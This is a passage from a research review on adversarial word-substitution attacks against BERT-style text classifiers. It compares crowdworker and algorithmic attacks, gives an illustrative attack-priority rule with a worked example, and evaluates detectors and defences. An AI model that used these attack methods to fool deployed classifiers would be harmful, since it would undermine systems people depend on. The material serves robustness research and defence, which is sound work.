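When people flipped the label, their substitutes were further from the original words on average (0.52) than when they failed (0.44), which is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy this habit. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the gap is roughly six standard errors if every pair is treated as independent. Pairs from the same review are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

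This may have happened in the review of the dull film. Most of the person's substitutions were close in meaning, but the loose one, "simplest" for "dullest", may well have had the most effect on the label, since three algorithms flipped it by changing only "dullest".

Morris and colleagues provide experimental evidence that closeness costs success. They raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required the sentence vectors to be more similar as well, and added a grammar checker. They had chosen both similarity thresholds by asking people when a change preserved the meaning. On IMDb, the average rating for preserving the meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06, but the success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. They then removed one restriction at a time:

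| Restrictions on TextFooler | Success rate on IMDb (%) |
|---|---|
| All three | 13.9 |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0 |
| Without the sentence-similarity limit | 45.0 |
| Without the word-similarity limit | 87.1 |

The word-similarity limit reduced attack success by far the most. It allows a cosine distance of at most 0.1, and human substitutions averaged 0.47, so most of them would probably fail it too. Restricting an attack to very close synonyms should therefore make its texts more faithful to the originals, but much less likely to succeed.

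Replacing words with close substitutes doesn't guarantee that the whole text stays close to the original. When Mozes and colleagues compared whole reviews using a sentence encoder, the successful human versions were an average distance of 0.043 from the originals, compared with 0.022 for BAE and 0.034 for Genetic, although these differences were not significant. BAE filters its candidates by sentence similarity and changes few words when it succeeds, which probably makes up for its distant substitutes.

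### Sentiment words

Mozes and colleagues conclude that people replace sentiment words more often than algorithms do. They counted a word as a sentiment word if the lexicon in NLTK, a Python library for language processing, gives it a positive or negative value. Sentiment words made up 22.9% of the words people replaced, compared with 16.5% to 21.8% for the algorithms, but only the difference between people and the algorithm BAE is statistically significant.

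The analysis also lacks a baseline, the share of sentiment words in the reviews as a whole. Genetic provides a rough one because it picks words without regard to sentiment, and 19.7% of the words it replaced were sentiment words. The share for people was only about three percentage points higher, so more than three-quarters of the words they replaced were not sentiment words.

The substitutes differ more clearly. About a fifth of people's substitutes were sentiment words, compared with a seventh of TextFooler's and Genetic's and fewer than one in twenty of BAE's, and all three differences are significant. SememePSO's share was almost the same as people's. It seems that people usually replaced one sentiment word with another, whereas BAE often replaced it with a neutral one.

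Sentiment words made up 23.7% of the words crowdworkers replaced in successful attacks and 22.5% in failed ones, so targeting them doesn't explain which attacks succeeded. The gap is larger among the substitutes, 24.0% against 19.3%, but by a rough calculation it is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. Changing sentiment words may still often be necessary to fool a sentiment classifier, which surely relies on them.

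### Antonyms

The share of sentiment words doesn't distinguish "awful" → "terrible" from "awful" → "awesome". For each attacker, Mozes and colleagues list the five substitutions that raised the sentiment value most and the five that lowered it most. The list for people includes "bad" → "great", "worst" → "best", "idiotic" → "excellent", "love" → "hate" and "enjoyed" → "hated". These edits plainly change the meaning, although the workers were told to preserve it.

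SememePSO similarly changed "amazing" to "terrible" and "awful" to "terrific". TextFooler changed "worst" to "greatest" and "annoys" to "excites", and BAE changed "bad" to "good". Genetic's most extreme changes were milder, such as "worst" to "gravest" and "fine" to "beautiful". These are the most drastic examples from each attack, and they don't show how common such reversals were.

Even so, all of them come from reviews that raters placed on the original side of the scale. This is possible because the writer of a long review makes their opinion clear in several places. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* includes a screenshot of the workers' web page, showing a review whose writer calls a documentary "dreadful" and "boring", admits that it had funny moments, and concludes that "overall it was not worth watching". If someone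 changed "boring" to "gripping", the review would be contradictory, but most readers would still call it negative.

Such a text counts as valid because readers assign it the original label, so a classifier that labels it positive is wrong. The classifier has given too much weight to real evidence of a more favourable opinion, which is not what people usually mean when they say that a synonym fooled a classifier. An attack that relies on reversals therefore reveals little about how the classifier handles harmless changes of wording.

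In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), workers also edited IMDb reviews, but with the opposite goal of changing the correct label. *CORE* (2022), which trained a retrieval model on those edits, notes that people changed the sentiment of a long review by editing only a few sentences, and that several sentences in a review only describe things like the plot or the cast. Whether an edited review is a valid adversarial example or has a new correct label may therefore depend on how many evaluative statements someone reverses. In the earlier attack experiment, 42% of people's successful attacks lost the original sentiment. The 2022 analysis of those attacks excludes these texts, so it probably understates how much human success depended on changing the meaning.

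The published distances are also slight evidence that successful human attacks contained more antonyms than failed ones. Counter-fitted vectors push antonyms apart, and the average distance for successful attacks was higher in these vectors (0.52) than in ordinary ones (0.49). For failed attacks, it was slightly lower (0.44 compared with 0.45). These differences are small and the two sets of vectors cover different words, so counting the antonyms directly would be a much better test.

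The training may have encouraged people to reverse words even though they had been asked not to, since the stage just before let them change words without preserving anything. The selection of texts may also have favored reversals. For each failed attack, the researchers kept the version that left the classifier least confident in the correct label, and reversing a sentiment word is a good way to lower that confidence.

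Automatic checks are likely to miss many reversals. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 leading candidates from each of several sources of substitutes, for words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles. They used WordNet, the thesaurus, to sort the candidates:

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
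|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted vectors produced no antonyms by this count, yet TextFooler, which uses such vectors, changed "dullest" to "neatest" and "annoys" to "excites". Such pairs reverse a judgment even though a thesaurus may not list them as opposites, so the count probably misses some reversals. The synonym count is too strict, because a word can suit a sentence without being listed in WordNet as a synonym of the original. News articles also contain fewer judgments than film reviews.

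Readers notice reversals more easily when they see the changed words instead of the whole text. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers single substitutions from news articles and Yelp reviews, with the surrounding words, and asked whether each one preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 7, TextFooler's substitutions averaged 3.47 and BAE's averaged 1.85. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues think that people who compare two long documents tend to call them similar because they don't examine the details.

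One study concludes that at least 96% of successful attacks are invalid, assuming that every substitution must preserve the meaning. TextFooler's successful attacks on the 170 reviews preserved the sentiment 93% of the time. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a review can keep its overall verdict while several of its words lose their meaning. The crowdworkers' substitutions have been tested only for whether the review keeps its sentiment, and many failed even that more lenient test.

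Reversed words also cause problems in adversarial training. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) describes "obstinate" adversarial examples, in which the correct label changes but the classifier's prediction does not, and creates them by replacing one word with its antonym. If a classifier is trained on reviews in which "great" has replaced "bad" but the label is still negative, it might learn to give such words too little weight. That would do limited harm on long reviews, but in a one-sentence review, where a single adjective can determine the correct label, the classifier could keep the same prediction when that adjective is reversed.

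### Saliency and the coloured display

Saliency was the only word-level measure that clearly correlated with human success in the expected direction. Mozes and colleagues averaged the saliency of the words people replaced in each review and found that this average correlated with success (r = 0.26). Replacing more salient words in a given submission also correlated weakly with a larger drop in the classifier's confidence (r = 0.12).

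A correlation of 0.26 is modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation in success. With little more than a hundred human texts in the analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.43. Some correlation is also expected because saliency is the change in the classifier's confidence when a word is removed. Mozes and colleagues reply that a drop in confidence after removing a word does not guarantee that a person can find a suitable substitute that also lowers it.

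A more serious problem is that the saliency of the replaced words depends on the review as well as on which words the person chose. If the classifier's prediction depends on one or two words, those words have high saliencies and the review is easy for anyone to attack. If twenty statements support the prediction, every word has a low saliency and the review is hard to attack. This difference between reviews could produce the correlation even if people chose words at random. Comparing the saliencies of the replaced words with those of the other words in the same review would show whether people favoured salient words.

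The causal evidence that choosing words by saliency helps an attack comes from algorithms. TextFooler became far less effective when Jin and colleagues made it choose words at random instead. But TextFooler and BAE already use saliency, so copying people's use of it would add nothing new to automated attacks.

It isn't clear that people used the coloured display. The saliency of a word barely correlated with when a worker replaced it (r = −0.05), so people did not work down from the most salient word as TextFooler does. However, this correlation includes only words that someone replaced, so the colours may still have influenced which words people chose to replace.

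The colours may also explain part of the interest in sentiment words. The classifier presumably relied on such words, so many of them would have had strong colours, and people may have read the colours as even stronger. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how people read such displays. In the study, 50 crowdworkers saw 150 short sentences from reviews. Each word's colour supposedly showed its importance to a sentiment classifier, but the colours were random. For each sentence, the workers rated one word's importance to the classifier from 1 to 7.

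Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but the workers also rated strongly positive and negative words as more important than their colours warranted. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answered the easier question of which words would matter to them. The sentiment effect did not reappear in a follow-up with real saliency scores, so it is less certain than some others, such as the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect and several other biases with Wikipedia texts.

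Mozes and colleagues mention that this bias may explain why people focused on sentiment words. If so, what looks like a human strategy is partly a product of the web page. But people might equally have chosen those words because anyone asked to change how a review comes across would start with "awful" and "great", and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Position and order

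People replaced words near the beginning and end of a review more often than words in the middle, and so did TextFooler and SememePSO. Mozes and colleagues suggest that readers pay more attention to these parts, but neither algorithm processes a review from left to right. Reviewers may simply state their verdict at the start and the end, where a search for influential words would find it.

Genetic and BAE spread their changes evenly. Genetic does so because it chooses words at random. The even spread is more surprising for BAE, which ranks words by saliency. This may be because BAE failed on more than half of the reviews. A greedy attack that fails works through its whole list of words, so its changes are spread out, whereas TextFooler nearly always stopped early.

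On average, the classifier's confidence changed about as much when people replaced words in the middle of a text as when they replaced words at either end. Copying people's preference for editing beginnings and ends would therefore probably not help an attack algorithm, particularly one that already measures saliency.

The order of edits mattered more. People's first few submissions changed the classifier's confidence most, and on average the effect dropped sharply after the sixth. Perhaps people tried their best ideas first. But they had to submit at least 15 versions of each review, so some later edits may have come from workers who had run out of ideas and were only trying to reach the minimum. Early edits also started from higher classifier confidence, so they had more room to lower it. All three explanations would produce the same pattern, but only the first would be evidence of skill.

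### The limits of the data

All these patterns come from a single dataset of film reviews, the only one of its kind when Mozes and colleagues wrote. They would like the analysis repeated on academic or journalistic writing, where people might choose words differently. They also consider 170 human texts too few to train a machine-learning model to find further patterns. They did not examine some obvious patterns, such as which parts of speech people prefer to replace.

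The 1,303 human substitutions come from at most 43 people, an average of at least 30 each, so a few workers with unusual habits could shift the results. The statistical tests appear to treat every word pair as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The test of the frequency gap also seems to include about 12,000 pairs, compared with 8,114 in the tests of sentiment words, perhaps because it covers texts that had lost their sentiment. Neither problem is likely to overturn the frequency gap, because 0.6 is far below the next lowest value, 1.5. They could much more easily overturn the difference in sentiment words, which is only a few percentage points.

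Mozes and colleagues point out that workers' command of English, experience with similar tasks and general cognitive abilities might affect how well they attack a classifier, but nothing is known about these traits in the 43 workers. An average over all of them could therefore hide which workers are worth imitating. If a handful produced most of the valid adversarial examples, their word choices would be more informative than the group's, but four reviews per person are too few to identify them.

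## Building the observed strategies into an automated attack

Mozes and colleagues end their analysis by suggesting that researchers harness human strategies to improve existing attacks and, eventually, the robustness of classifiers. They don't say how. An algorithm needs each habit as a rule with a number in it, such as the largest distance allowed between a word and its substitute, and the choice of number can decide whether the attack works at all. Four of the habits translate fairly directly:

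| What people did | Possible attack component | Existing counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chose fairly close substitutes | A limit on cosine distance | TextFooler has one, at 0.5 |
| Chose fairly common words | A penalty that grows with the frequency gap | No explicit one, though Genetic's language model may have a similar effect |
| Replaced sentiment words slightly more often | A bonus for sentiment words in the word ranking | None, but saliency already puts many of them near the top |
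| Submitted few versions | A cap on queries | Any attack can have one |

### An illustrative scoring rule

The cap affects how the other three components should work. For each word it attacks, TextFooler submits every remaining candidate, which is too expensive if the attack is allowed only a handful of submissions. It is cheaper to put the candidates in order first, using quantities that need no further queries. The following rule does this. It is an illustration, not a published method:

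P(w → c) = s(w) + β·m(w) − λ·max(0, g(w, c)), if d(w, c) ≤ τ

P is the priority of replacing word w with candidate c. The saliency of w, in percentage points, is s(w), and m(w) is 1 if w is a sentiment word and 0 if it isn't. The frequency gap between the two words is g(w, c), which doesn't affect P when c is the more common word. The cosine distance between them is d(w, c), and the attack discards any candidate whose distance exceeds the limit τ. It submits the others in order of priority, taking the closer word first in a tie, and stops when the label flips or after B submissions.

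Suppose a classifier is 96% confident that "A dull script leaves the talented cast stranded" is negative. The numbers in this example are invented. "Dull" is a sentiment word with a saliency of 20 points, and "stranded" has a saliency of 22 points but isn't in the lexicon. The bonus β is 5 points, the penalty λ is 3 points per log unit, the limit τ is 0.5, and the cap B is five submissions.

| Substitution | Distance | Frequency gap | Priority | Confidence in "negative" afterwards (%) |
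|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull → boring | 0.15 | −1.0 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 98 |
| dull → flat | 0.45 | 0.5 | 20 + 5 − 1.5 = 23.5 | 58 |
| stranded → stuck | 0.40 | −1.2 | 22 | 88 |
| dull → drab | 0.30 | 2.0 | 20 + 5 − 6 = 19 | 45 |
| stranded → marooned | 0.25 | 1.5 | 22 − 4.5 = 17.5 | 71 |
| dull → jejune | 0.20 | 6.0 | 20 + 5 − 18 = 7 | 47 |
| dull → quiet | 0.70 | −0.4 | discarded | 38 |

The attack tries "boring", "flat" and "stuck" without success, then flips the label with "drab". These four substitutions took four queries, and measuring the saliencies took nine, one for the original sentence and one for each of its eight words, for a total of 13.

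Removing one component at a time shows the benefits and drawbacks of each. Without the distance limit, the attack would succeed on its second submission with "quiet", but the sentence would no longer criticise the script. Without the frequency penalty, it would also succeed on the second submission, with "jejune", which few reviewers would write. Without the sentiment bonus, it would need five submissions to reach "drab", but if "marooned" had flipped the label, the bonus would have delayed success by one submission. With a cap of three, the attack would have made one fewer query and failed.

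### The cost of close substitutes

A limit sets the maximum distance, so the average distance of people's substitutes, 0.47, doesn't translate directly into one. If the distances followed a bell curve with their standard deviation of 0.19, a limit of 0.5 would rule out more than two in five of the substitutes that people chose. TextFooler already has this limit. A tighter one would rule out even more of those substitutes, so the reason to adopt it would be to preserve meaning rather than to imitate people.

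The stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built rarely succeeded on IMDb reviews. They had set its word-distance limit of 0.1 by asking people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. To set the limit on sentence similarity, they generated texts at five levels, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten judgements on each of 100 texts per level. At 0.98, judges agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning. The attack fared about as badly on four other datasets:

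| Dataset | Meaning preserved, 1 to 5 (before → after) | Success rate, % (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5 → 7.2 |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1 → 14.8 |

The task in SNLI and MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so the effect isn't limited to sentiment classification. As on IMDb, the limit on word distance lowered the success rate the most. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%.

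The stricter version of TextFooler made altered short reviews harder to tell from real ones. Judges were right 69.2% of the time with the original and 58.8% with the stricter version, compared with 50% for guessing. In a review that praised a film's "clever bits", the original wrote "clever smithereens" and the stricter version wrote "clever traits", and both versions flipped the label.

A limit of 0.1 may be stricter than necessary, because Morris and colleagues asked about word pairs without a surrounding sentence. "Flat" doesn't generally mean "dull", but it's a fair substitute when the subject is a script. People can judge this from the context, which a fixed limit on word distance doesn't take into account.

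A more thorough search recovered little of the success rate lost under the strict limits. On short film reviews, Morris and colleagues kept those limits but replaced TextFooler's greedy search with Genetic's. The success rate rose from 10.6% to 12.0%, and the average number of queries rose from 27 to 4,432. The greedy attack had used 77 queries under the looser limits, so stricter limits also reduce the number of queries, because the attack has fewer changes to try. A low query count is therefore poor evidence of efficiency if the success rate has also fallen.

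The strict attack also produced much less training data, generating 825 adversarial examples from 9,595 short reviews, compared with 7,382 from the original TextFooler. Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data and trained five models on each version. Neither set significantly changed how well the classifier resisted new attacks. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly with TextFooler's examples and rose slightly with the strict ones.

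### Frequency and sentiment

The reason to use a frequency penalty is to make the attack's text more natural and harder to detect, not to make the attack more successful. Without the penalty, an attack can choose very odd words. You and Lowd give an example from PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. In a sentence about a Korean film, it replaced "female" with "distaff" and introduced "axerophthol", an old name for vitamin A.

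The penalty doesn't account for whether a common word is a suitable substitute. "Good" is more common than most of the words it could replace, so substituting it for "bad" would incur no penalty. BAE made this substitution in another of You and Lowd's examples. The distance limit has to prevent such reversals, but the last section's examples show that it often fails.

The sentiment bonus has the weakest support of the four components. If the classifier relies on a sentiment word, that word already has high saliency, so the bonus counts the same evidence twice. The bonus changes the order only when the lexicon and the saliency disagree, and saliency directly measures what this classifier responds to. The bonus could still help an attack that had no access to saliency, since looking up a word in a lexicon requires no queries.

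A lexicon also scores words one at a time. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm". "Hard" and "resist" express praise only together, and the attack identifies the pair as the words that keep the prediction positive. A bonus for individually positive words would go to "enthusiasm" instead. For a task such as sorting news by topic, someone would first have to decide which words should get the bonus.

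### The cost of a query cap

A cap on queries is easy to add but isn't a strategy, since it only makes the attack give up sooner. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT under several caps:

| Dataset | Maximum queries | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (20 words on average) | 50 | 13.7 |
| | 100 | 51.9 |
| | 150 | 73.2 |
| IMDb reviews (215 words on average) | 400 | 40.3 |
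| | 700 | 66.0 |
| | 1,000 | 75.0 |

The lowest query caps weaken attacks most because ranking the words uses up many of the allowed queries. With a cap of 50 queries, TextFooler has only about 30 left to try substitutes after ranking the words in a 20-word review.

Designing the attack around the query limit helps, but long texts remain hard to attack. Liang and colleagues allowed PivotAttack and seven other attacks 100 queries per text, and the classifier returned only a label. PivotAttack flipped BERT's label on 47.5% of short film reviews but only 9.7% of Yelp reviews. Yelp reviews average about 150 words, so 100 queries are too few to test each word once.

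To match people's 11 submissions, an attack would therefore need information about which words matter before it receives the text. It could get this from earlier attacks on the same classifier, much as BufferSearch does, or from a second classifier that it can query freely. Either source would make a bigger difference than the cap.

### People choosing from an algorithm's candidates

Instead of reducing human judgement to a formula, an attack can leave some of the decisions to a person. You and Lowd's interface allows this, using BAE, PWWS and TextFooler against RoBERTa. It offers four conditions:

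- **Auto:** an algorithm attacks the text, and the participant only rates the result.
- **Manual:** the participant edits the text with no help except the classifier's prediction after each attempt.
- **Select:** the algorithm marks up to five key words and offers a list of substitutes for each. The participant picks one or types another, and immediately sees the new label and confidence.
- **Saliency:** the participant edits freely with the help of the updating saliency map.

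In the pilot, You and Lowd produced 532 different adversarial examples from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. With help, they reached success rates comparable to those of the algorithms. They rated the hand-edited texts higher for grammar and plausibility than the automatic ones. Editing by hand took more effort than the automated attacks but fewer queries.

One sentence describes a road trip with "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". The classifier was 62% confident that it was positive. The PWWS algorithm replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate", which flipped the label but made nonsense of the brand name. A person then edited the same place to read "Pabst cheap beer", which made sense and also flipped the label, with the classifier 83% confident that the sentence was negative.

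The example is appealing, but it was an easy case. The classifier was already unsure about the original, and the person replaced two words with one, which a word-substitution attack doesn't allow. "Cheap" is also less flattering than the name it replaced, although few readers would take the sentence as a complaint.

You and Lowd conclude from the pilot that people and algorithms together are more effective than either alone. This conclusion can't be based only on success rate, since they acknowledge that the automatic attacks may have flipped more labels. It also depends on the quality ratings, and You and Lowd often rated their own texts. The pilot shows little more than that the interface works.

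The planned full study would have about 54 native English speakers each write around 45 adversarial examples. Three people would attack each text independently, and separate raters would judge the results without knowing who or what had produced them. This would fix the pilot's main weakness, but participants would complete the Auto and Manual conditions before the two assisted ones, so practice could explain part of any improvement.

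The study was awaiting ethics approval when the pilot appeared in 2022. Wencong You and Lowd don't seem to have published any results from the study, and it's unclear whether they ran it. Wencong You's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, lists the pilot and later work on backdoor attacks, which plant hidden triggers in a classifier's training data.

*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) describes a later system that also involves people, this time for Tibetan. The system has four stages: building the target classifier, generating adversarial examples, assembling a high-quality benchmark from them, and evaluating robustness. Its purpose is to produce test data, not to compare human and automatic word choices.

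### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

No one seems to have published a direct test of the proposal, which would involve adding a component derived from human behaviour to an attack and then removing it to measure the difference. Four recent attacks partly resemble the proposal because they reward similarity, penalise awkward wording or reduce the number of queries, but these ideas come from earlier algorithms. The papers on PivotAttack and on a modified version of PWWS don't cite the crowdworker studies.

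The modified PWWS comes closest to testing one component. In *A Modified Word Saliency-Based Adversarial Attack on Text Classification Models*, Waghela, Rakshit and Sen (2024) kept PWWS's ranking and candidates but added two checks on the substitutes. The first uses BERT to pick words that fit the context, and the second favors the substitute that leaves the whole text most similar to the original. People make both checks when they choose a word.

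The changes helped a little. Against one network trained on IMDb reviews, the modified attack lowered accuracy to 4.8%, compared with 5.5% for PWWS, and replaced 3.3% of words instead of 3.8%. Against another network, trained on news topics, it lowered accuracy to 49.0%, compared with 56.2% for PWWS. Morris and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because a strict similarity limit forbids distant substitutes, whereas a preference for similar texts still allows them when nothing better is available.

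Waghela and colleagues added both checks at the same time, so the comparison can't show which one helped. They also didn't report whether readers still gave the altered texts their original labels, and some of the alterations are poor. For example, the attack turned "layered richness" into "superimposed fertility" and changed the surname of the actor Steven Segal to "George". The average query count is also puzzling, at 120 to 126 on every dataset. Ranking words by testing each one separately would take more queries than that for an IMDb review of average length, so the reviews may have been unusually short.

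LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, resembles the illustrative rule more closely, since it uses a weighted score to decide which versions are worth a query. It starts by replacing words with random synonyms until the label flips, then looks for a better version that still fools the classifier. The score multiplies two parts:

1. The first part favours changes at positions that have often flipped the label in earlier attempts on the same text.
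2. The second part measures quality. It gives half its weight to changing fewer words, a quarter to the similarity of the whole text, 15% to grammar and 10% to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text.

Rare words usually raise perplexity, so the last term loosely resembles the frequency penalty. Guo and colleagues chose the weights by trying different values, without reference to human attacks.

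They tested the two parts of LBA's score, quality and position, together and separately on short film reviews. LBA changed 14.0% of words with both parts, 16.6% with quality alone and 19.6% with position alone. Of the versions it submitted, 28.8% flipped the label with both parts, 21.8% with quality alone and 30.6% with position alone. Adding quality to position thus slightly lowered the flip rate. The test removed all four quality measures at once, so it doesn't show the effect of any one of them, such as similarity or perplexity.

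Ten volunteers labelled LBA's altered IMDb reviews with the original sentiment 90.6% of the time, and its altered short reviews 70.4% of the time. The attack used the same score on both, which again suggests that greater length does more to preserve a review's sentiment than any constraint does.

PivotAttack looks for a small group of words that keeps the prediction stable when the other words change. It builds the group one word at a time and uses most of its queries on groups that look promising but remain uncertain. When Liang and colleagues chose the words at random instead, the attack's success rate against an LSTM, an older type of network, fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on brief film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

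In a small study, ten participants generally found PivotAttack's word choices more reasonable than those of LimeAttack, a competing method that also picked words such as "of". This shows that PivotAttack's choices made sense to people, but not that people would have attacked the same words.

The crowdworkers changed several words per review on average, but SP-Attack, introduced in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish et al., 2024), may replace only one. Before attacking any text, it uses the classifier's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, to find the 50 words that flip the most predictions. It then tries these words at different positions in the text. Of the versions that flip the prediction, it picks the one with the best balance of similarity and perplexity.

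Against BERT on short film reviews, SP-Attack succeeded 93.5% of the time, and human raters said that 93% of its texts kept their original label, compared with 69% for TextFooler. Changing fewer words seems to protect validity better than imitating people's many small edits would. However, preparing the attack requires access to the classifier's inner workings, and even then the attack needs many queries. With the published settings, it collects 50 versions of each text that change the classifier's prediction before it chooses one, so it makes at least 50 queries unless it runs out of candidates.

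SP-Attack also led to a fairly successful defence, in which Xu and colleagues trained classifiers further on texts with one word replaced, choosing many of the replacements by gradient. The defence cut SP-Attack's success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7% on news topics and from 93.5% to 61.8% on short film reviews, while barely changing accuracy on ordinary texts. It made no difference on the film reviews for a smaller relative of BERT. The replacements didn't have to preserve meaning, so at least some gains in robustness are possible without human-like substitutes.

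Neither SP-Attack nor the other three attacks prompt a large language model for substitutes, even though the paper's subtitle mentions such models. BAE uses a language model, but only to fill gaps. A current chatbot could read the whole review and follow an instruction to choose a common word with the same meaning. This would probably imitate people more closely than a distance limit and a frequency penalty, though the result would depend on which words the model tends to choose as synonyms.

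Researchers could test the proposal directly by running TextFooler on the same texts with a fixed number of queries, switching each component on and off, and asking readers to label every text that flips the prediction. To distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 65%, they would need up to about 1,500 texts for each version of the attack. Computing would be cheap at that scale, and most of the cost would be paying the readers.

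## Detecting attacks by the rarity of their words

A defender can leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a separate program that flags texts someone seems to have altered. Most attack algorithms replace words with much rarer ones, so a detector can look for rare words. Maximilian Mozes, Pontus Stenetorp, Bennett Kleinberg and Lewis Griffin built such a detector in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. Three of them later analysed the crowdworkers' word choices and found a much smaller difference in frequency between the original words and their replacements, so the detector might miss human attacks.

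### How the detector works

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) tries to undo an attack and checks whether the classifier changes its mind:

1. It looks up how often each word of the text occurs in the classifier's training data and selects the words whose log frequency is below a threshold δ.
2. For each selected word, it collects the synonyms in WordNet and the nearest neighbours in a space of ordinary word vectors (six neighbours for IMDb, eight for SST-2).
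3. It replaces the word with the most frequent of these candidates, provided that the candidate is more frequent than the word itself.
4. It queries the classifier with both versions and compares the confidence in the label first predicted.

If X is the text, X′ the version with the replacements, y the label predicted for X, and f(·)_y the confidence in that label, the detector flags X when

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

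The second threshold, γ, controls the rate of false alarms. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues set it so that the detector flagged at most 10% of a set of unaltered texts. They chose δ by trying several values on texts that a simple algorithm had attacked, so δ is tuned to that algorithm's attacks.

One of their examples is the sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa labelled positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa labelled the result negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS then replaced the two rare words with more frequent ones, which happened to be the original "smart" and "sweet". RoBERTa's confidence in "negative" fell from 0.563 to 0.001, a difference of 0.562. If γ were 0.05, the detector would flag the text.

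### Detection scores

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues tested the detector on four attacks against RoBERTa, using 2,000 IMDb reviews and 1,821 SST-2 sentences. Two of the attacks were Genetic and PWWS. The other two replace randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms. Random picks any synonym, while Prioritized picks the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

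| Attack | IMDb: attacks caught (%) | IMDb: F1 | SST-2: attacks caught (%) | SST-2: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.5 | 86.6 | 61.3 | 71.0 |
| Prioritized | 92.0 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Genetic | 81.5 | 85.4 | 57.0 | 67.7 |
| PWWS | 76.4 | 82.3 | 65.6 | 74.2 |

The detector also flagged 9.3% of the unaltered IMDb reviews and 11.4% of the unaltered SST-2 sentences. DISP, an earlier detector that needs two BERT networks, had a higher F1 score in only one of the eight comparisons.

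These F1 scores are for equal numbers of attacked and unaltered texts, which is unrealistic for most websites. If Genetic had attacked one IMDb review in a hundred, the detector would raise about 82 correct alarms and 920 false ones per 10,000 reviews. With a stricter γ, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. At false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, it caught 33.6% to 90.0% of attacks on IMDb and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2.

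### A defence that swaps words at random

Hauser and colleagues also noticed that attacks introduce rare words, but they drew a broader conclusion: attacks succeed mainly by feeding the classifier poor text. Their estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning starts from single substitutions. If v is the share of an attack's substitutions that people accept, and p(i) is the share of its successful texts with i substitutions, then

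P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) · vⁱ.

For TextFooler, v is 0.24, so a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one substitution, 6% after two and 1% after three. Averaged over the texts, the chance is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The formula treats substitutions as independent, which they aren't. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimates too high, since readers probably become less tolerant as the changes add up.

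Their defence prepares BERT for such text in two steps. During training, it finds the words in each text that most influence the prediction and replaces them with neighbours in the counter-fitted vector space, favouring more distant ones because attacks do the same. It then adds the altered texts to the training data. When BERT classifies a text, the defence makes eight versions of it, each with 40% of the words (apart from stop words) swapped at random for neighbours. It adds up BERT's outputs for the eight versions and picks the label with the highest total.

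| Classifier | News: accuracy (%) | News: TextFooler's success rate (%) | Yelp: accuracy (%) | Yelp: TextFooler's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.6 | 85.0 | 97.3 | 90.5 |
| With altered training texts | 94.8 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 29.8 |
| With random swaps as well | 93.8 | 3.9 | 96.6 | 4.4 |

The defence is probably weaker than the last row suggests. TextFooler attacked the classifier without the random swaps, and the defence then processed the finished texts. A real attacker would query the whole system and could look for substitutions that survive the swaps. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be difficult but did not try it.

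The training step is more convincing, because TextFooler attacked the retrained classifier directly. Retraining took five and a half hours on the news data, compared with 160 hours for adversarial training that generated new attacks during training. The slower method gave better protection on news, with an attack success rate of 34.5%, but worse protection on Yelp, where Hauser and colleagues stopped it early.

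### Would the detector miss people's edits?

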